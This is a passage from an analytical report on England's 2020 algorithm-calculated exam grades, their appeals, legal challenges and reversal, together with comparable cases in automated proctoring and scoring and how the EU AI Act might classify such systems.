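4. It had a time limit like the real exam's.
5. Students took it by 20 March 2020, when schools closed.
6. Teachers marked it to the exam board's scheme, or one aligned with it, before the school submitted its estimates.
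7. They graded it to the board's standard.
8. The school could produce the paper, the mark scheme and evidence of the marks for everyone taking the subject.

Schools did not need to have kept students' mock exam scripts, so an exam board could have confirmed that a mock took place and that somebody recorded a mark, but often could not have checked the marking. The board would have relied heavily on a form and a declaration signed by the head. Marked coursework also counted, which helped students at schools that had not held mocks before they closed.

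The conditions for an appeal were strict, but the dispute was about a cap on the grade awarded. A successful appeal would give the student the lower of the mock grade and the teacher-estimated grade. A student with a calculated C, an estimated B and an A in the mock would get a B. Ofqual explained that mocks rarely cover the whole course, whereas teachers had considered all of a student's work. Head teachers replied that the cap broke Williamson's promise and penalised students whose schools had estimated cautiously. The department said the cap was Ofqual's decision. Geoff Barton, who led the Association of School and College Leaders, called the process "surreal and bureaucratic" and said ministers would do better to let the teachers' grades stand.

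Ofqual withdrew its mock exam appeals policy at 10.50pm, hours after publishing it, according to Dickens in *Ofqual REMOVES mock exam appeals policy just hours after publication*. In its *Statement on our earlier announcement, 15 August 2020* (2020), Ofqual said only that its board was reviewing the policy. On 19 August, the exam board Pearson confirmed in its *General Qualifications Appeals FAQs* (2020) that there was no appeal based on mocks because the teachers' grades had made it unnecessary.

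Because of the cap, no student could have gained more from a mock appeal than everybody received two days later without appealing.

### Appeals and university places

Universities see A-level results a few days before students do and decide on places before results day, so a correction was most useful before then. All the routes offered to students came later.

| Date in 2020 | Route to a better grade | University admissions |
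|---|---|---|
| 6 August | Ofqual confirms the grounds for appeal | Students hold conditional offers |
| 12 August | Ministers promise to accept mock results | Universities are deciding on places |
| 13 August | Schools can see the calculated grades and prepare appeals | Universities confirm or refuse places and fill gaps through Clearing |
| 15 August | Ofqual publishes and withdraws the mock conditions | Clearing continues |
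| 17 August | Teacher-estimated grades replace lower calculated grades | Some popular courses are already full |
| 7 September | Deadline for urgent appeals | Last date to meet the conditions of an offer |
| 5–23 October | Autumn A-level exams | Term has started |
| 17 December | Autumn A-level results | Most first-year students have finished a term |

If schools had appealed a tenth of the 281,000 A-level entries whose grades the model lowered, the exam boards would have had to settle about 28,000 cases in the 15 working days between results day and 7 September, or around 1,900 a day. GCSE results also came out during that period. The Department for Education's *Reassurance for schools and students on result appeals* announced on 15 August that the government would make appeals free, which would have encouraged schools to submit more of them. A student who won an appeal on 4 September could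 still have found their university course full.

The autumn exams were open to every student who had entered for the summer, and the government set aside £30 million to help schools with rooms, invigilators and fees. They were a real alternative for students willing to wait a year, but those who sat them in October had been out of school since March.

An appeals process works only if its designers plan backwards from the date when others will rely on the result. For example, if universities make their decisions on 10 August, and a school needs a week to gather evidence and the exam board another week to judge it, the school must see the doubtful grades by 27 July. Ofqual instead planned forward from the day the grades would be ready.

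### The threatened court cases

Some students went to lawyers instead. Foxglove, a group that campaigns on technology and the law, backed Curtis Parfitt-Ford, an 18-year-old at a comprehensive school in west London. Statewatch's *UK* (2020) reproduces Foxglove's announcement of a first legal letter on 12 August, the day before results. On 14 August the law firm Leigh Day sent a letter before action, the formal warning that precedes a request for judicial review, in which a judge decides whether a public body has acted lawfully.

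Leigh Day's *Law firm threatening legal action over A-level grades* (2020) summarises the legal arguments against the grading model. Parliament had given Ofqual the objective that qualifications should reliably indicate a student's "knowledge, skills and understanding", and the lawyers argued that a grade set largely by a school's history did not. They said the model ignored teachers' predictions, which were relevant, and used the school's past success, which was irrelevant. They also said it differed from what Ofqual had described in its consultation, and that it treated classes of different sizes irrationally, so that a student predicted an A in both mathematics and further mathematics might keep it only in further mathematics. They argued that the model also breached data-protection law by profiling students unfairly and inaccurately.

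No judge ruled on any of these arguments. The first looks the strongest because it rests on Ofqual's own statute, but Ofqual could have pointed to Williamson's direction under the same Act.

Parfitt-Ford had done well under the model himself and was acting for other students. Tes reported that the Good Law Project, another campaign group, was preparing a separate case. In *We put a stop to the A Level grading algorithm!*, Foxglove credits its legal threat, together with petitions and national anger, with forcing the reversal. The threat probably added to the pressure, but Scotland had already abandoned its model and the government was losing the argument in public. Even an urgent hearing would have come after universities had given away many of the places.

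### The rule on automated decisions

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data-protection law, still applied in the UK in 2020. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is "based solely on automated processing". The article makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by law. Even then, the person affected must normally be able to give their view, contest the decision and have a human intervene.

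Ofqual argued in its privacy statement that the rule did not apply because people were involved at the start and end of the process. Teachers produced the estimates and rankings, and exam board officers reviewed the outcomes before signing them off.

The officers' sign-off is the weaker half of the argument that the grades were not solely automated, because the officers looked at subjects and some schools, and nobody considered whether a particular student deserved a B. The teachers' part is harder to dismiss. In a normal year, examiners mark the scripts and a calculation turns the marks into grades, and hardly anybody would call an ordinary A level a solely automated decision. But an examiner's mark largely settles the grade, whereas a teacher's ranking in 2020 settled only the order in which students received the grades the model had allotted.

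Lawyers disagreed at the time about whether Article 22 applied. IAPP's *A forgotten right gets into action in UK A-Level controversy*, published by an association of privacy professionals, called the question debatable but said the grades appeared to come entirely from an algorithm. If Article 22 did apply, a student could have demanded a fresh decision from the exam board. Writing about a similar model in *A dystopian story about COVID-19, Artificial Intelligence setting grades and the GDPR*, Cyndecka argued that human input does not exempt a decision from the rule unless a person weighs the result before it becomes final. That seems the better reading, since otherwise the rule would exclude almost any system that people supply with data.

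The EU's Court of Justice took a broad view of the rule in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA calculated how likely people were to repay a loan and passed the score to lenders, who made the decisions. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The ruling matters more for remote proctoring, where the vendor supplies a suspicion score and the university decides, than for the 2020 grades, because it doesn't settle whether teachers' rankings counted as human involvement. A university that accuses nearly everyone above a certain score would be drawing strongly on it, but the State Bar of California, which dropped more than 98% of its flagged cases, would not.

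The UK had left the EU by then, so its courts are not bound by the ruling. Parliament has since rewritten the British rule in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, and the new version took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if it has "no meaningful human involvement", and anyone judging this must consider how far the decision relies on profiling. The old rule prohibited such decisions unless an exception applied, but the new one generally allows them, with tighter limits where they use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. The organisation must tell people about the decision and let them comment on it, contest it and get a human to intervene.

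Under the new wording, an officer's signature on a whole subject's results would probably not count as meaningful involvement in one student's grade. But the 2020 grades could still have gone out, because the safeguards apply only after the decision is made. The original rule has the same timing problem. The GDPR generally gives an organisation a month to respond to a request, so a student who asked for human intervention on 13 August 2020 might not have heard back until 13 September, six days after the deadline for meeting a university offer.

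### The International Baccalaureate grades

The data-protection challenge that got furthest in 2020 concerned the International Baccalaureate (IB), a school-leaving qualification that students take in about 150 countries. The challenge did not depend on Article 22. The IB's Swiss-based organisation also cancelled its exams that spring, and calculated grades from students' coursework, their teachers' predictions and a "school context" factor based on earlier results at the student's school. Every student taking a subject at the same level in the same school got the same factor.

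The IB had better evidence about individuals than Ofqual did, because external examiners had marked the coursework. Still, when results came out in early July, thousands of students received much lower grades than their teachers had predicted. By 16 July, complaints from students and parents in Norway had led the Norwegian Ministry of Education and Research to send the IB its *Request for information regarding the assessment and awarding model* (2020).

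Norway's data-protection authority went further. On 8 August it gave notice that it intended to order the IB to correct the grades. O'Hare and Amparbeng, in *How Norwegian students' privacy rights might protect their futures*, explain that it relied on three general principles of the GDPR:

- The grades were unfair, because they depended partly on how other students had done at the same school, and a good student at a school with a weak or short record would lose out.
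- They were not transparent, because the IB had not disclosed how much weight each factor carried.
- They were inaccurate as personal data, because a school's history might not reflect a student's ability.

Tobias Judin, the authority's head of international work, said that a school's results had confined its students to a segment "even though all students are different", according to the University of Bergen's *Spring guest lectures in data protection and GDPR*.

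These principles apply whether or not a human took part, so the authority did not need to decide what "solely" means. All three objections would have applied at least as well to England's grades, except that Ofqual published its formula on results day. The IB had defended its model partly by noting that Ofqual had approved it.

The IB had until 21 August to respond to the authority's draft notice. On 17 August, the same day England gave up its calculated grades, the IB announced that it would adjust its results using coursework and predicted grades, as Gulf News' *Board announces decision after students around the world complained about low grades* (2020) reported. Mishcon de Reya's *Will ICO have to investigate the International Baccalaureate algorithm?* (2020) notes the IB's assurance that nobody would receive a lower grade than before. It is hard to say how much the notice contributed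 to the decision, because it was only a draft and complaints were coming from all over the world. The adjustment came about six weeks after the results, when universities had already turned some students down.

### Accusations that collapsed at Dartmouth

Remote exams need a different kind of review because there is usually no publication date to work back from. The accused student needs to see the evidence, and someone must have checked what it means.

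Neither happened in time at Dartmouth College's medical school in New Hampshire. In March 2021, the school accused 17 students of cheating in remote exams because logs from Canvas, the website that held their course materials, appeared to show them opening relevant pages during closed-book tests. The students said they had less than 48 hours to respond, did not receive complete logs, and had about two minutes each to defend themselves at online hearings.

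The school dismissed seven cases and acknowledged in at least one that automatic processes had probably created the data. It punished the other ten students, with penalties that included expulsion. Nine of them had pleaded guilty, and some later said they had not cheated but had been advised to plead guilty. New York Times journalists and outside software experts then showed that a phone or laptop could generate Canvas activity while nobody was using it. In June the dean, Duane Compton, dropped all the charges and apologised.

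The logs were not evidence that the students had cheated or that they hadn't. The school could have found this out by leaving a few devices logged in to Canvas, untouched, and reading the logs the next day. A hearing could not make up for that missing test, because the panel misunderstood the logs in the same way as the accusers. An institution that treats guilty pleas like these as confirmation may also overestimate the strength of its evidence.

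### Room scans and European rulings on proctoring

Students have also challenged the monitoring itself. Before a remote chemistry test in February 2021, Cleveland State University, a public university in Ohio, had Aaron Ogletree scan his bedroom with his camera. In August 2022 a federal judge ruled that the scan violated the Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable government searches. That December the court barred the university from scanning his room again without getting his consent or offering him a reasonable alternative.

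The decision has limited reach because it came from a trial court, whose rulings do not bind other courts, and because the Fourth Amendment does not restrict private universities. It also came a year and a half after the test. A university can give students most of the benefit sooner by offering a supervised room on campus to anyone who objects to a scan.

European data-protection authorities have reached different conclusions about remote proctoring in cases with different facts. In 2021 Italy's authority fined Bocconi University in Milan €200,000 over its use of Respondus. It found that the university had not informed students properly, had no valid legal basis for processing their biometric data, and had not adequately protected data sent to the United States. The Danish authority examined the IT University of Copenhagen's use of another product, ProctorExam, and found no breach, according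 to *The Danish Data Protection Agency* (Rosengaard, 2021), a report on the university's own website. The university had used the software for a single exam, in spring 2020, when it could not hold written tests on campus.

Both rulings, and the final decision on Robin Pocornie's complaint in Amsterdam, came long after the exams they concerned. They can guide universities in future, but a student with an exam next week needs an answer from their own university before then.

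### The mis-scored essays in Massachusetts

In the summer of 2025, a third-grade teacher in Lowell, Massachusetts, caught an automated scoring error in time for it to be corrected. A computer had scored most of the essays on the state's annual school tests, and she noticed that some of her pupils' preliminary scores did not match their essays. She told her principal, and the query reached the state's education department. The testing contractor, Cognia, found about 1,400 essays with wrong scores and rescored them before the state released final results.

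The state had planned a human check, with people also scoring about 10% of the essays. If that sample was random and covered the faulty scores, it should have included around 140 of the 1,400. Either the fault arose after the check or nobody recognised the pattern. Unlike the people doing the check, the teacher knew what her pupils could usually do and had the essay and the score side by side.

She also saw the scores while they were still preliminary. Teachers in England in 2020 knew their students just as well, but they first saw the calculated grades when those were already official. If schools had seen the grades a week early, with a short form for reporting any that looked wrong, teachers could have checked the model's results as she did.

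### Failures, checks and dates

The last column gives the latest point at which each check could still have helped most of the people affected.

| Failure | Check that would probably have caught it | Latest useful date |
|---|---|---|
| The aims for the 2020 grades conflicted | Work through Taylor's example of 1,000 likely A students with ministers | April 2020 |
| Ofqual's accuracy test assumed perfect rankings | Have pairs of teachers rank the same students, then rerun the test with that much disagreement | May 2020 |
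| Nobody knew how many students would lose university places | Combine the 2019 applicants' offers with the model's predictions for that year | June 2020 |
| The small-class rule favoured independent schools | Run the model with and without the rule and compare types of school | Early July 2020 |
| Top students at schools with weak records lost grades | Count the A*s earned in 2019 that the model would have removed, and ask schools about this year's doubtful cases | Late July 2020 |
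| Ministers promised mock appeals before any rules existed | Draft the conditions and try them on real mock records at a few schools | Before the promise on 12 August 2020 |
| The IB marked students down for their school's record | Recalculate without the school factor and have examiners review the grades that change | June 2020 |
| Ireland's program used students' worst subjects instead of their best | Have a second team write its own program, or calculate one class by hand | Before results on 7 September 2020 |
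| Software flagged more than a third of California's online bar candidates | Count the flags in the compulsory mock exam | September 2020 |
| Respondus often lost sight of students with darker skin at Louisville | Run an honest mock exam with paid volunteers of different skin tones | Before the first graded exam in autumn 2020 |
| The Amsterdam university could not readily compare Pocornie's exams with other students' | Require the vendor to keep every face check, with its time and outcome | Before signing the contract |
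| Dartmouth mistook automatic activity for cheating | Leave devices idle and read their logs | Before the charges in March 2021 |
| Duolingo's proctors upheld false alerts more often against some nationalities | Plant fake alerts in finished sessions | Before proctors judge real candidates |
| A computer mis-scored 1,400 essays in Massachusetts | Let teachers compare essays with preliminary scores | Before final results in autumn 2025 |

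## Keeping public confidence: openness, outside scrutiny and timing

Ofqual tested the 2020 grading model and found no evidence that it was biased against any group of students, yet it was dropped within four days of the A-level results because of public opposition. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland used different models and abandoned theirs too.

One explanation for the loss of public confidence is that the grades were about as fair as they could be but officials explained them badly. In that case, the next organisation to use such a system needs to communicate better. Another explanation is that people will not accept a grade that depends on their school's past results, however well anyone explains it, which would mean a different system is needed.

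### What people could find out before results day

Ofqual consulted on the model's principles in April 2020, then released a package of information on 21 July and presented it at an online symposium for about 150 people. Ofqual (2020) summarised the package in a letter of 6 August to Robert Halfon, the MP who chaired the Commons Education Committee. Ofqual expected national A-level results to rise by about 2% and the vast majority of grades to be the same as the teachers' estimates or one grade away. It said it would not publish the complete method until results day, because students might otherwise learn their grades early or wrongly believe they had.

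Michelle Meadows, an Ofqual director, later told the Education Committee that the regulator had essentially held back only the algebra and the definition of a small school. But Duong, in *How bad were Ofqual's grades*, objects that the public also had to wait until results day for the accuracy figures. Ofqual's reason for waiting applied to some of this information and not to the rest:

| Information | Published | Could it have revealed grades early? |
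|---|---|---|
| Principles of the model | April | No |
| General description and expected national results | 21 July | No |
| Accuracy in the 2019 test | 13 August | No, it concerned earlier students |
| Formula | 13 August | Only to someone with the national tables and a school's own data |
| Small-class thresholds | 13 August | Yes, to schools with exempt classes |

A school with three students in a subject could have worked out from the thresholds that its estimates would stand. The accuracy figures would not have revealed anyone's grade. They were what ministers and parents most needed to see, because they implied that about four in ten grades would be wrong even if teachers ranked students perfectly.

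Ofqual had also wanted to avoid influencing teachers' estimates, but that reason no longer applied once schools had submitted them in June. The Royal Statistical Society (2020), the professional body for British statisticians, argued that nobody could have gamed the system after that.

In a statement issued the day before the A-level results, the Office for Statistics Regulation (2020), the watchdog for official statistics, backed Ofqual's decision to wait. It feared that organisations would try to recreate the models and publish confusing estimates of their own. They might have, but they would also have tested the model free of charge. Huy Duong had used data from a single Oxford school to warn MPs that the method had "virtually no chance" of being fair to individuals while controlling grade inflation. He quoted that warning in a reader's comment under an article by Whittaker (2021), *Watchdog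 fears public bodies will avoid statistical models following exam grading backlash*.

### The statisticians' offer and the secrecy terms

The Royal Statistical Society first offered Ofqual its help on 9 April. Its three technical worries were that teachers would overestimate grades, that rankings would be uncertain, especially in the middle of a class, and that schools' results might not be stable enough for the model to rely on them as heavily as it did. Ofqual's 2019 test assumed perfect rankings, so it could not address the worry about uncertain ones.

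The Society also suggested two of its Fellows as advisers because it thought Ofqual's advisory group had too few independent members. Meadows told MPs, however, that only one of the group's ten members worked for an organisation linked to an exam board, and that another sat on the Society's own education policy group.

Ofqual asked the two Fellows to sign a confidentiality agreement, and Ofqual and the Society later argued in public about what it covered. The Society wrote on 14 August that the agreement would have stopped the Fellows commenting "in any way" on the final choice of model for some years. Taylor replied for Ofqual that it covered only confidential information shared within the group.

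Ashby and Witherspoon (2020), the Society's president and a vice-president, then accepted that the Fellows could have discussed anything Ofqual published. But for five years the Fellows could not have revealed anything unpublished about who had set the limit on grade inflation or how Ofqual had settled the trade-offs. Those decisions most needed outside criticism, so the Society's main complaint was fair, although its original letter overstated the restriction.

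The Society had asked about the terms on 13 May. Ofqual replied 51 days later, on 3 July, without discussing them. By then schools had submitted their estimates, and the results were six weeks away.

Ofqual needed some confidentiality because the advisers would see data about schools and unfinished versions of the model. It could have kept the schools' data confidential permanently and lifted all other restrictions on results day. Recording any dissent in the minutes would have met another of the Society's concerns.

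### Warnings from MPs, a former official and an exam board

The Education Committee's *Getting the grades they've earned* (2020) came out on 11 July, a month before the A-level results. In it, MPs asked Ofqual to publish its grading model immediately. As Dickens reported in *5 ways MPs believe this year's grading system can be made fairer*, they warned that disadvantaged students could miss out because of inaccuracy and bias. Schools Week described a SchoolDash study that predicted losses for thousands of pupils at fast-improving schools. The committee published the formal response to its report on 24 September, six weeks after the results.

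Other warnings were made in private. MacNamara (2020), a senior Cabinet Office official, described them in *Exam results 2020*, a note she wrote to the prime minister a week after the reversal. The public inquiry into the pandemic released it in 2025. Sir Jon Coles, who ran a large group of schools and had been a director general at the Department for Education, wrote to the department on 24 June. He objected that the model ignored teachers' grades except in very small classes. Williamson met him on 15 July and then told Ofqual he was concerned about how many grades would fall. According to the department, Ofqual replied that it could not make the model more flexible, and the discussion turned to appeals.

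Coles had warned that the approach risked getting hundreds of thousands of results wrong, and Ofqual's own test supported his warning. Halfon recalled the warning in *Cancellation of 2020 exams and 2021 exams series* (2020), a letter to Williamson.

On 31 July Tim Oates of Cambridge Assessment, which runs the OCR exam board, told the department that the model would disadvantage between 400 and 4,000 unusually strong students, depending on how they were counted. He suggested giving their names to universities or UCAS so that admissions staff could treat them more sensitively. This would have required no change to the model or to any grade, and universities would have had the names before they made their decisions. The department passed his warning to Ofqual, and officials decided to rely on appeals.

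Cambridge Assessment criticised the model Ofqual chose, but The Key's *Exam board 'proposed algorithm'* reports that the board had itself submitted it. The board wrote to ministers and Ofqual again on 14 August, blaming the correction to national standards for some of the strangest results and suggesting that GCSE results be delayed and rerun. Ofqual called this "astonishing" and incorrect, according to Tes' *Exam board 'warned DfE about grading problems in July'* (2020). The board had also told the government of a student with a D in mathematics and an A in further mathematics, the harder subject. The reversal on 17 August meant that nobody had to settle the technical dispute.

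Ofqual's own board was also worried. Minutes seen by Tes show that at an emergency meeting on 4 August it was "very concerned" that some students would get unreliable results, but concluded that it had no defensible way to deal with this beforehand. On 7 August Ofqual briefed the prime minister's office about the risks to outlier students and improving schools, and the effect on small classes. When Halfon asked why Ofqual had not done a trial run on the 2020 data, Meadows replied that it had compared the calculated grades with teachers' estimates and searched for anomalies. But it had not looked closely at schools. Tes reported that on results day Ofqual offered its data to the department for school-level analysis "that we just don't have the capacity to do".

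Halfon's committee faulted Ofqual for not voicing its doubts when its chief regulator gave evidence in June. Taylor's defence was that an independent regulator should not ignore a minister's policy because it doubts the public will trust the result. That is a fair reason for carrying on with the work, but it does not explain why Ofqual kept its doubts from the parliamentary committee to which it was accountable.

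MacNamara thought the 31 July decision to leave outliers to appeals was wrong, and that many of the faults could have been corrected beforehand. She added that the government had the results well before it released them, so it could also have moved results day.

### Scotland's results came first

Scotland published its results on 4 August, nine days before England. Swinney (2020), in *Deputy First Minister*, told the Scottish Parliament a week later that the Scottish Qualifications Authority (SQA), the national exam body, had adjusted 134,000 estimates. Just under 76,000 candidates had at least one grade lowered. LBC's *Scottish government reverses controversial downgrading of exam results* (2020) reports that 124,564 grades were lowered, about a quarter of those awarded.

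Critics focused on Highers, the exams most Scottish students use to apply to university. According to figures reported by Banbury FM, the SQA had cut pass rates from teachers' estimates more than twice as much in the most deprived areas as in the most affluent. John Swinney, then Scotland's education secretary, pointed out that pass rates had nonetheless risen more among students from deprived backgrounds than in any other group. Ofqual was about to offer the same kind of reassurance in England, although it had not worked in Scotland.

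Swinney withdrew every lowered grade on 11 August. He still thought grade inflation was a reasonable concern, but decided it mattered less than the risk that young people, particularly those from working-class backgrounds, would conclude that the system was against them. The Higher pass rate rose to 89.2%, 14.4 percentage points above 2019. Under the SQA's adjusted grades, the increase had been 4.2 points.

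Taylor told MPs that the Scottish reaction seemed to be about disadvantage, and Ofqual was confident that its own model did not penalise disadvantaged students. Ministers responded by promising to accept mock exam results. MacNamara called Scotland a "dress rehearsal" that the government had failed to act on.

Priestley's *National Qualifications experience 2020*, a review that Swinney commissioned, found that people had been warning since April about the effects on disadvantaged students. The SQA told Priestley that it had held back details of what the model would do because it wanted to avoid causing stress. The SQA regretted only that the planned appeals never ran, not the technical method, but it accepted that the public would not tolerate such a statistical approach again.

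A Scottish director of education, who oversees schools for a local council, told the review that analysing the area's results had taken an hour and forty minutes. Checking results across Scotland before release therefore looks feasible. In England, officials would have had to ask schools directly, because many do not answer to a local council.

### The statistics regulator's review

The Royal Statistical Society asked for a formal review on 14 August 2020. Humpherson agreed four days later for the Office for Statistics Regulation, which he led, in *Review of statistical models used for grading 2020 exam results* (2020). The regulator published the resulting report, *Ensuring statistical models command public confidence*, in March 2021.

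Its staff examined the process in all four nations, from ministers' instructions to the planned appeals. They met the four exam regulators, read public documents and compared what they found with the Code of Practice for Statistics, which sets standards for trustworthiness, quality and value. They did not aim to judge how well any regulator had performed.

They concluded that the regulators had acted with integrity and that winning public confidence would always have been extremely difficult. Still, they thought the regulators had put a lot of faith in a model's ability to predict one grade for each student in each course while also holding national standards steady. They also found that:

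- the regulators had not fully explained how uncertain the results were;
- there was limited agreement among professional statisticians on the method;
- people had reviewed few individual results before release, although it was predictable that the media would focus on students whose grades were far from their teachers' estimates;
- tests of public acceptability had concentrated on the process and not on what it would do to individuals.

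The report contains 40 lessons for people who build models. It also warns those who commission them that a statistical model may not be the best way to meet the need, and that even "right" results may be unacceptable to the public. It recommends that government bodies consult the National Statistician, the UK's most senior official statistician, before developing advanced models of high public value. It also recommends a clear record of who commissions a model and who builds it, which would have helped in 2020, when Ofqual and the department each attributed key decisions to the other.

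The regulator was partly reviewing its own position, because it had endorsed keeping the models back until results day. It spoke to the exam regulators but not to students, so its account of why the public objected is informed opinion rather than a measurement.

The Royal Statistical Society worried in *RSS welcomes the publication of OSR's review of the use of models* (2021) that public bodies would now avoid models altogether. It cited Williamson's promise to MPs in January 2021 to "put our trust in teachers rather than algorithms", which it said misread what had gone wrong. The Society thought the 2020 approach had relied too much on a model and the 2021 plans risked being too lax. It preferred to use statistics to identify schools whose grading looked odd and query them, without adjusting individuals' grades. It believed this could have been done legally and fairly in 2020 if more grade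 inflation were accepted, but nobody had publicly debated the choice.

### Bad explanation or a bad basis for grades?

There is evidence that officials explained the grades badly. After the A-level results, Ofqual sent press enquiries to the Department for Education, and Halfon's committee called it "wholly unacceptable" that Ofqual's leaders had stayed out of public view. Ofqual said it had followed advice not to give interviews. The Department for Education (2020) insisted that changing 39% of teachers' grades was not "downgrading". Exam boards also use statistics to set grade boundaries in a normal year, and most people accept the results without understanding the method. The statistics regulator thought that the unfamiliar process in 2020 may have looked entirely new and machine-led.

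But better explanations did not keep the other models in use. The SQA published its method with its results, and the Welsh and Northern Irish regulators made public videos explaining theirs. Understanding the model did not make people support it either, as the Society's statisticians, Coles and the exam board's researchers understood it better than almost anyone and were among its earliest critics.

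Opinion polling also suggests that explaining the grades better would not have been enough. *A majority of UK voters think that teachers alone should set this* (Bush, 2020) reports a survey of 2,000 voters, published the day after the A-level results. In it, 52% wanted grades based solely on teachers' judgement and 15% disagreed, even though 45% expected schools to inflate grades. Asked for their preferred solution, 37% chose teachers' grades, 29% chose exams once schools reopened and only 15% chose moderation using schools' past results, so many voters seem to have preferred inflated grades to ones based on a school's record.

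However, the respondents were answering in the middle of a scandal, and nobody had first explained the model to them. There was also distrust before there was a model to explain. The Sutton Trust's *A Level Results Polling 2020* (2020) reports that 72% of university applicants already thought in April that the grading would be less fair than in a normal year. When YouGov (2021) asked 4,943 adults about the following year's plan for teachers to base grades on mock exams, coursework and essays, 55% called it fair and 22% unfair.

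Research suggests that both the result and the procedure matter. *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making*, a 2021 review, describes a study of automated university admissions. Students who thought the outcome or the process was fair were less likely to intend to protest, but only their view of the process affected whether they would leave the university. The review found no consistent public preference for human decisions over automated ones, so a general dislike of algorithms probably cannot explain what happened in 2020.

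Ireland is the closest comparison. Its calculated grades did not depend on schools' past results, and they remained in place apart from corrections for coding errors. That supports the view that the use of schools' past results was the problem in England. But the share of grades lowered in Ireland was also less than half that in England at A level, and Ireland could learn from England's experience.

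On balance, what the grades were based on mattered more than how they were explained. Students objected to being downgraded on evidence that was not about them, and a clearer explanation would have made that more obvious. Openness would still have been valuable, because critics could have raised their August objections in June, when there was still time to change course.

Ofqual could have cheaply tested whether a fuller explanation would make people more willing to accept the grades. It could have shown several hundred students and parents a case like that of a student whose teachers estimated an A* but who got an A because of the school's past results. Half would have read a full explanation of the grade and half a single sentence. If both groups had rejected the grade at about the same rate, ministers would have had evidence that better communication would not save the policy.

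### What the reversal did to students and universities

UCAS's figure of about 15,000 rejected applicants is sound, with some qualifications. Nine in ten had chosen a more selective university, according to UCAS, and only 7% came from the areas where the fewest young people go to university.

By 11 September, 87% of this group had places at their first or insurance choice or at a comparable university, and fewer than 10%, at most about 1,500 people, had no place, according to UCAS's *Students supported to return to preferred choices* (2020). The 87% includes people who accepted a comparable alternative, so it does not show how many got back into their first choice. UCAS also revised its wording to "up to 15,000" because some courses had conditions besides grades.

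The government lifted its cap on student numbers, which let universities admit more people but did not give them more laboratories or accommodation. Thousands of students taking BTECs, which are vocational qualifications, waited even longer for their results. Halfon's committee found it "mystifying" that officials had apparently considered these students only at the last minute.

Anders, Macmillan and colleagues found that the restored grades also gave pupils with more educated parents an unfair advantage. The reversal came too late to help the government politically. Walker reported in *How much has the A-level debacle damaged the Conservatives?* (2020) that three-quarters of Britons told YouGov the government had handled the results badly.

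### Resistance to remote proctoring

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024), a study of why organisations abandon algorithms, found that the people responsible were significantly more likely to respond promptly when criticism was highly visible. The 2020 grades reached hundreds of thousands of families on one morning, and students could protest against a single government, whereas opponents of proctoring had to win over each campus separately.

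The University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign announced in January 2021 that it would stop using Proctorio after summer 2021 because of concerns about accessibility for disabled students. Two months later, the Vancouver senate of the University of British Columbia voted to restrict software that records candidates and analyses the recordings automatically.

Critics of proctoring companies also faced legal risks that Ofqual's critics did not. In September 2020 Proctorio sued Ian Linkletter, a learning technology specialist at the University of British Columbia, who had posted links to its training videos on Twitter. The company argued that he had disclosed confidential material. Erik Johnson, a student at Miami University in Ohio, posted extracts of Proctorio's code while criticising it, and the company used copyright complaints to get the posts taken down. The Electronic Frontier Foundation,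 a digital rights group, sued Proctorio on his behalf in 2021, and they settled the following year.

Vendors have good reason not to teach people how to cheat. But lawsuits also deter the staff and students best placed to notice faults, much as the secrecy terms kept two statisticians out of Ofqual's advisory work. A university can protect its staff and students by insisting on a contract that lets them test the software and publish what they find.

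### The public register and Ofqual's position on AI

The UK government introduced its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. Public bodies use it to publish a record of each algorithmic tool, covering its purpose, its data and how people oversee its decisions. These records help outsiders discover that a tool exists, but one would have made little difference to the 2020 grades unless Ofqual had published it in June. Ofqual did release far more detail than the standard requires, but only on results day, when it was too late to use it.

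In April 2024, Ofqual said that exam boards may not use AI as the sole marker of students' work, because its rules require human judgement in marking. It left room for other uses, such as checking the quality of examiners' marking. The ban on AI as sole marker would not have stopped the 2020 grading model, which awarded grades without marking any work.

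## Deciding whether an educational system is legally high-risk

The EU's AI Act, in force since August 2024, might not have covered the 2020 grading model even if it had existed then. The Act's duties for high-risk systems, such as testing and human oversight, apply only to software that counts as an "AI system" and has a purpose on a list of high-risk uses. Some systems that meet both conditions are exempt, and a separate rule bans a few uses altogether.

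The provider, usually the vendor, classifies its own product before selling it, based on the purpose it intends for the product. A university or exam body should also classify the product itself, because vendors save money if their products are not classified as high-risk.

### Is it an AI system?

Article 3 of the Act defines an AI system as one that runs on a machine, works with some autonomy, and infers from its input how to produce outputs, such as predictions or decisions, that can affect the world around it. It may or may not keep learning after release.

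Most of this fits the 2020 grading model easily. The exam boards ran it on computers, and it produced grades that nobody had chosen one by one. Under the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025), that is enough autonomy, even if people supply all the input by hand. It is harder to decide whether the model "infers", because Recital 12 in the Act's preamble excludes software that runs on "rules defined solely by natural persons".

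There is a good case that Ofqual's model falls outside the EU AI Act's definition of an AI system. The Commission excludes software that follows fixed instructions without any learning, reasoning or modelling, and very simple predictions, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average. Ofqual's model used fixed rules to combine averages, a national table and a ranking. The Commission also treats long-established use as a sign of basic data processing, and exam boards had used prior attainment to predict national results for years.

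The argument for counting the model as AI is that people did not "solely" define its rules. People wrote the formula, but the boards used past students' results, rather than their own judgment, to work out that 36.1% of students in the top GCSE band should get an A*. They then looked for the national cut-scores that came closest to a target. A spam filter, which the Commission uses as a standard example of AI, also learns from past examples how inputs relate to outcomes. The averages that the Commission excludes serve as rough baselines or general statistics, whereas Ofqual's determined what a particular student received.

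That last argument is weaker than it sounds, because the definition depends on how a system works, regardless of the stakes. The model probably falls outside the Act, since counting past results by band is closer to a spreadsheet calculation than to a spam filter. A court could disagree, because the Commission's guidelines are not binding and the Commission warns against applying the definition mechanically.

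A machine-learning model trained by Ofqual on the same data would almost certainly have counted as an AI system under the Act, even if it had predicted grades more accurately. Exam authorities therefore have some reason to prefer a crude formula, even though it can just as easily cause a student to lose a university place.

Proctoring software is easier to classify, because face detection and face recognition use trained models. Some flags come from plain rules, such as the one for a resized browser window, but a product that combines them with face detection is still an AI system. A browser that only blocks other programs probably doesn't count as one. The Canvas logs that Dartmouth misread were ordinary records of page visits, so a European university that made the same accusations from such logs would not have been using AI.

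### Is the use on the list?

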